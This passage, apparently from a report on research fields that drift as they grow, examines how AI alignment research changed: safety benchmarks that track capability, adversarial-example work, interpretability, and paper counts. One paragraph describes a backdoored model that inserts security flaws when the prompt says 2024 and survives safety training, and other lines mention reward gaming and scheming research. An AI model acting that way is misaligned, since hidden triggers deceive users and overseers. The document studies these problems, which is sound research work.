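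Chu and Evans propose two reasons. First, readers and reviewers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, so authors tie their papers to famous ones and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to known work. Second, new ideas compete with one another for attention. In a small field, a good paper can spread gradually as people find it in other papers' references. Around 1980, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so in a subject with 1,000 papers a year. In the largest subjects it took less than a year, which suggests that papers that weren't highly cited right away rarely became so later.

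The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because fields also get older as they grow. In the *Supplementary Information* to their article, Chu and Evans try to separate size from age. Within a given subject, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation between successive rankings, about the same rise as with 15 years of ageing. That is a little over a third of the rise the simple comparison implies. They also found that the same researchers cite famous papers more often as their field grows, so newcomers who haven't read widely are at most part of the cause.

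A stable list of famous papers is an imperfect sign of stagnation. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure protein, has held first place every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that the field has kept advancing. Better evidence of stagnation comes from genetics, where *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) found that scientists neglect promising genes they already have the technology to study. Possible causes include a lack of ready-made materials and the career prospects of junior researchers, much as Fujimura's account would suggest.

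Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers for 2025 would still put alignment near the bottom of Chu and Evans's range of field sizes. But those papers compete for readers with the rest of AI, one of the largest subjects in science.

### When a loose name or a new question helps

People can cooperate without agreeing on what their shared words mean, and a loose name makes that easier. A strict definition of nanotechnology would have left Drexler's supporters with few allies and probably much less public money. Cognitive science also gained from being open. Its founders assumed that the mind works with symbols, but in the 1980s the journal published work on artificial neural networks, which don't need them. Gentner says the arguments were fierce and improved the field. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, so a stricter journal would have kept out one of the most important ideas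 in the subject. *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, another response to Núñez and colleagues, argues that cognitive science is thriving, though not in the way its founders expected.

The new question can also be better than the old one. Trastuzumab and imatinib, two cancer drugs that reached American patients around 2000, both act on the products of oncogenes. Work on narrow questions that students could finish in the 1980s helped make such drugs possible, but it did not produce the single explanation of cancer that some oncogene researchers had promised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists still have no unified way of classifying cancers, although early work on cancer genomes raised hopes of one. Treatments that use the immune system have become some of the most important in oncology, so the move away from immunology looks less wise now than it did at the time.

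Nanotechnology's original question may have been a poor one. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued that Drexler's atom-placing machines could not work. The chemists and materials scientists who took over the name produced working technologies, including the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells.

Society could do without Drexler's machines, so little was lost when scientists stopped trying to build them. But cancer patients needed an answer to the original question, and oncogene research has to be judged by whether it helped them. Alignment is closer to cancer, because companies may still build a very capable system even if researchers find it too hard to establish whether it will do what its developers intend, and study something easier instead.

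### Which causes recur

Vague definitions clearly helped the word "nano" spread, and they may have made it harder for cognitive scientists to agree on what they had failed to achieve. Vagueness cannot explain the other two cases. Shannon's terms had exact mathematical definitions, and oncogene research attracted people because its questions were so precise. A vague name probably makes relabelling easier, whereas a precise, convenient problem makes reframing more likely. A funder who tightens a definition to keep out relabelled work could therefore speed up reframing.

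Funding tied to a field's name is the best-supported cause of an influx, though only in two of the four fields. Grodal traced how resources drew people into nanotechnology, and Fujimura's interviewees said they had followed the funding. Shannon blamed publicity and fashion and did not mention grants. In cognitive science, the size of psychology seems to have mattered more than any source of funding.

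The claim that fields drift because newcomers end up judging one another's work is mostly conjecture. Fujimura reports one person's account of one talk promoting oncogenes at a cell biology conference. That person said most of the audience were awed and could not evaluate the weaknesses in the data. Gentner's reviewers applied their own discipline's standards to other people's work, and many had presumably been in the field for years. Nobody in any of the four cases measured whether panels with more newcomers made worse decisions.

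All four fields are also well known partly because somebody complained about them or wrote their history. Fields that absorbed many newcomers without trouble would attract less comment, so we cannot tell from these cases how often an influx does harm. A researcher could investigate this by choosing the fastest-growing of Chu and Evans's 241 subjects, regardless of reputation, and asking people who joined each one before it grew whether anyone still works on the questions that brought them in.

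## How alignment research has changed as it grew

Researchers in machine translation once used "alignment" for matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of its English translation. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions this older meaning before giving the current one, making a model's outputs match human expectations. Its chapter on alignment focuses on training a model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. A student who first learns the word there will probably picture a helpful chatbot rather than a very capable system with the wrong goal.

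### From wrong goals to helpful chatbots

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety from philosophers who feared superintelligent machines to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned that fear into five tasks for machine-learning researchers, including stopping systems from gaming their rewards and supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was an early response. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people choose, so nobody has to define exactly what a good answer is. The company in Levine's example could have trained its recommender this way instead of counting viewing time. RLHF also made chatbots much more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to work on it.

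By 2023, researchers had begun to use "alignment" for work that trained language models on human feedback. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) described a step "from AI alignment to LLM alignment" and counted RLHF as substantial progress on the older problem, but warned against studying language models apart from it. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) called alignment a "rhetorical placeholder" that few people object to in principle but that has no shared definition, and noted that a large literature was collecting human feedback in its name. People concerned with present harms also use the word. Roytburg and Miller found that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers ask whose values a system serves.

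Human preferences have since become a large research subject. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that papers on preference alignment had passed 200 a year by 2025. Companies contributed heavily to this work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classed 20% of the generative-AI papers it collected from companies as safety and reliability work, compared with 14% of those from universities. The companies' safety and reliability papers were mostly about alignment and testing.

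Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers published at conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 398 dealt with alignment training, the category closest to tuning chatbots, while only 14 dealt with scheming and deception, and two with control. Scheming, deception and control are much closer to the original worry about capable systems with wrong goals, but researchers often publish work on them as preprints, company reports and forum posts, which the count leaves out.

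### Safety scores that measured capability

Hendrycks had urged the field to build safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), he and his colleagues checked what the existing ones measured. The title is their term for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum, known as the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models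 tended to score worse on safety. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure adds little new information.

| Benchmark | A model scores well if it | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
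| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests in manipulative prompts | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. MT-Bench matters most here because it was a standard test of alignment in the chatbot sense. A company could train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise and announce progress on alignment without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues blame public relations, the habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety work, and researchers who describe capability work as safety to win grants. They do not measure how much each contributes.

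A topic with a high correlation can still be useful for safety. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 78% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that researchers often use to study how people could supervise more capable systems. But these experiments test whether a weaker judge gets more reliable answers with a new method than without it, which a model's own score on the questions doesn't measure.

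Readers raised other objections in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the paper. One pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so the correlations may partly reflect the history of AI development. If every company started removing knowledge about weapons from its best models, WMDP's strong negative correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. A developer could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the paper's authors agreed that the figures depend on the models and ability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models improve. Another reader noted that if all models get nearly the same score, nobody can advertise much progress, even when the correlation is high. An author conceded that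 the paper should probably have said so.

Later work supports the objection about the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The correlation between models' ability to recognise harmless records and their general knowledge was 0.85 among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, also disappeared among 18.

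Wang and colleagues also found a cruder fault. R-Judge's headline score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, be right in that same share of its warnings, and score 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, though all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

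Researchers have also built tests whose scores do not mainly reflect capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents resort to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability using LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had examined ratings from the same site, which then had a different name, as an alignment benchmark.

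### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a model. In the best-known version of the problem, an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most a small amount, such as 8 out of 255 brightness levels, and the defender must build a classifier that still gives the right answer. As with other benchmarks, the simple rules, public images and clear score made it easy for newcomers to start.

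Carlini (2018), a security researcher, kept a list of the papers that followed. It had passed 1,000 by November 2019 and held 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda has continued the list with an automatic classifier and had found 2,806 more papers by 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month. The classifier's criteria may differ from Carlini's, but the subject is evidently still active.

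Many of these papers gave security as their motivation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether the rules these papers followed matched any real threat. They argued that anyone who studies such rules for the sake of security should describe at least one realistic situation in which they would apply, and said that even a rough attempt at this was "the bare minimum". For example, a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign, so he has no reason to limit himself to changes too small to see. The broad question of whether a system stays safe when someone tries to make it fail had become a narrower one about imperceptible changes to pixels, a clear case of reframing.

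Even the narrow problem proved difficult. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), later researchers broke more than 50 defences that leading conferences had published. Public leaderboards with common rules then made results more trustworthy. Since then, many researchers have moved on to language models, where the threats are more believable because people do try to get chatbots to help with crimes. But *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* argues that the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and even harder to evaluate. Outsiders may also catch fewer bad defences, because testing a large model is expensive.

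The field therefore works on more realistic problems than it did in 2018, but it is harder to tell whether anyone is solving them. The 2025 proposal for simpler, more measurable objectives would make progress easier to see, but it might repeat the mistake that Gilmer and colleagues described.

The original problem was artificial, but studying it had some value because it revealed a weakness that general progress did not fix. When Ren and colleagues compared image models, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 98% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes had a correlation of −42%. Larger and better models could therefore be expected to handle the photographs, but not the deliberate changes. Some of the people who studied the problem, including AgentDojo's builders, were also ready to test language models when the need arose.

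### Mechanistic interpretability

Alignment researchers were newcomers to interpretability. Language researchers had been publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar and meaning since at least 2016. They held their first workshop dedicated to the subject in 2018, and their main conference added a track for it in 2020.

Around the same time, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models. He wanted to distinguish studying how a network computes its answer from the then popular method of highlighting which pixels influenced it. The distinction made sense in computer vision. But in 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, where other researchers were already using similar methods to look inside networks.

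*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The strictest covers only research that identifies cause and effect inside a network, and a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. Other people use the word for whatever the community around Olah's work produces, or for all interpretability research. When it refers to a community, it describes who wrote a paper rather than the methods they used. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in a popular guide that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed one technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it.

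The two communities had been publishing in different places. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared AI might cause human extinction. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, so the older community seldom saw their work. When their papers reached conferences, language researchers complained that they ignored earlier work, and one said they kept reinventing probing.

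Many of the complainers' colleagues adopted the label anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to students looking for advisers and funders looking for people to support. If so, established researchers were relabelling their work in the newcomers' terms. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history draws largely on papers and public posts, so it can't show how many people changed only the label. They belong to the older community themselves, though they also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

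The communities have since drawn closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a joint agenda with contributors from AI companies, non-profits and universities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Saphra co-wrote, reports that once-scattered groups have increasingly converged under the term. It proposes a stricter definition, which requires research to examine a model's internals and to test cause and effect by changing them.

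More recently, interpretability researchers have divided over the purpose of their work. Some want tools that improve safety soon, even without a full understanding of the model, while others want a complete account of how it works. Barez and colleagues also say that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". Interpretability made up 761 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, so the contribution of about a third of the field's conference papers to safety depends partly on whether that assumption is correct.

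### What the newcomers and a wider field added

The older interpretability community brought methods that its critics in alignment might not have thought to develop. Language researchers had trained small classifiers, called probes, to check whether a network's internal activity contained information such as a word's part of speech. They found that, without proper controls, a probe could appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, and they developed better ways to test probes. Alignment researchers could use both the probes and the lessons about testing them.

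Barez and colleagues describe a case in which probes, a technique earlier used to study grammar, helped detect deception. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, but in later work simple probes of the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. Researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, so a model that learned to deceive on its own might be harder to catch.

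A wider field also makes it easier to build a career. Doctoral students need papers that a hiring committee will recognise, and these were hard to get when the community published on forums. Conference tracks and workshops provide a place to publish them, and reviewers who are likely to know the earlier literature. None of this takes researchers away from the original problem as long as the people it attracts would otherwise have worked on something else.

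Researchers also disagree about which problem AI safety began with. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds growth since 2016 and a large body of work on keeping systems safe while they learn from rewards. Researchers who studied how a robot can explore without breaking anything can reasonably say that they were already working on AI safety. To them, a definition that starts from superintelligence seems to be the more recent one.

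### Share and amount

Suppose 40 of a field's 50 papers one year are about capable systems with wrong goals, and five years later the field publishes 1,000 papers. If 120 of those are on that problem, its share has dropped from 80% to 12%, but the amount of work has tripled. The work has been diluted, and the main difficulty is finding it among the other papers. If only 20 are on the problem, its share is 2% and the amount of work has halved, perhaps because researchers moved to subjects with more funding.

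Silva and Oduro's percentages for alignment can be turned into approximate numbers of papers:

| Group of safety topics | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and threat evaluation | 18% | 6 | 60% | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |

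Interpretability's share fell by more than 20 percentage points, even though its output grew about twentyfold. Agent foundations, the theory of what an agent's goals and beliefs are, lost nearly all of its share, though the number of papers hardly changed. Judging by these figures, newcomers did not drive the theorists out but added little to the theory. The number of papers at the ten conferences nearly tripled over the same period, so agent foundations did not keep up with machine learning as a whole.

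The figures for 2020 come from only 34 safety papers, and reclassifying two of them would change a group's share by about six percentage points. Much of the early theory appeared on forums, so the number at conferences could stay flat while the number elsewhere rose or fell sharply.

A better count would include preprints, company reports and forum posts, and the analysts would define core work before they started. Core work is hard to define because someone who worries about superintelligence and someone who studies robots would define it differently. The analysts could use both definitions and see whether the amount of core work rises or falls under each. Several people should read each paper without knowing its date, since the two language models in Silva and Oduro's study often gave different answers about whether safety was central.

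Papers are also a poor measure of effort. A theorem may take two years and a new safety score two weeks, so the analysts would need to know how much time and money went into each subject. Tracking individual researchers would also help. If 30 of the 40 people who worked on wrong goals in 2020 had switched to tuning chatbots by 2025, and 60 beginners had joined, the number of researchers would have risen from 40 to 70, but most of the experience would have been lost. Sceptics such as Yudkowsky would expect this loss to do more harm than one would guess from the total.

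None of these counts would detect reframing, because papers can keep the old topic's name while addressing an easier question. To check for it, the analysts could take papers on supervising stronger models from 2020 and 2025, remove the dates, and ask readers what a developer could learn from each result, if correct, about a system more capable than its supervisors. If readers answered "nothing" more often for the newer papers, the question had changed even though the number of papers had grown.
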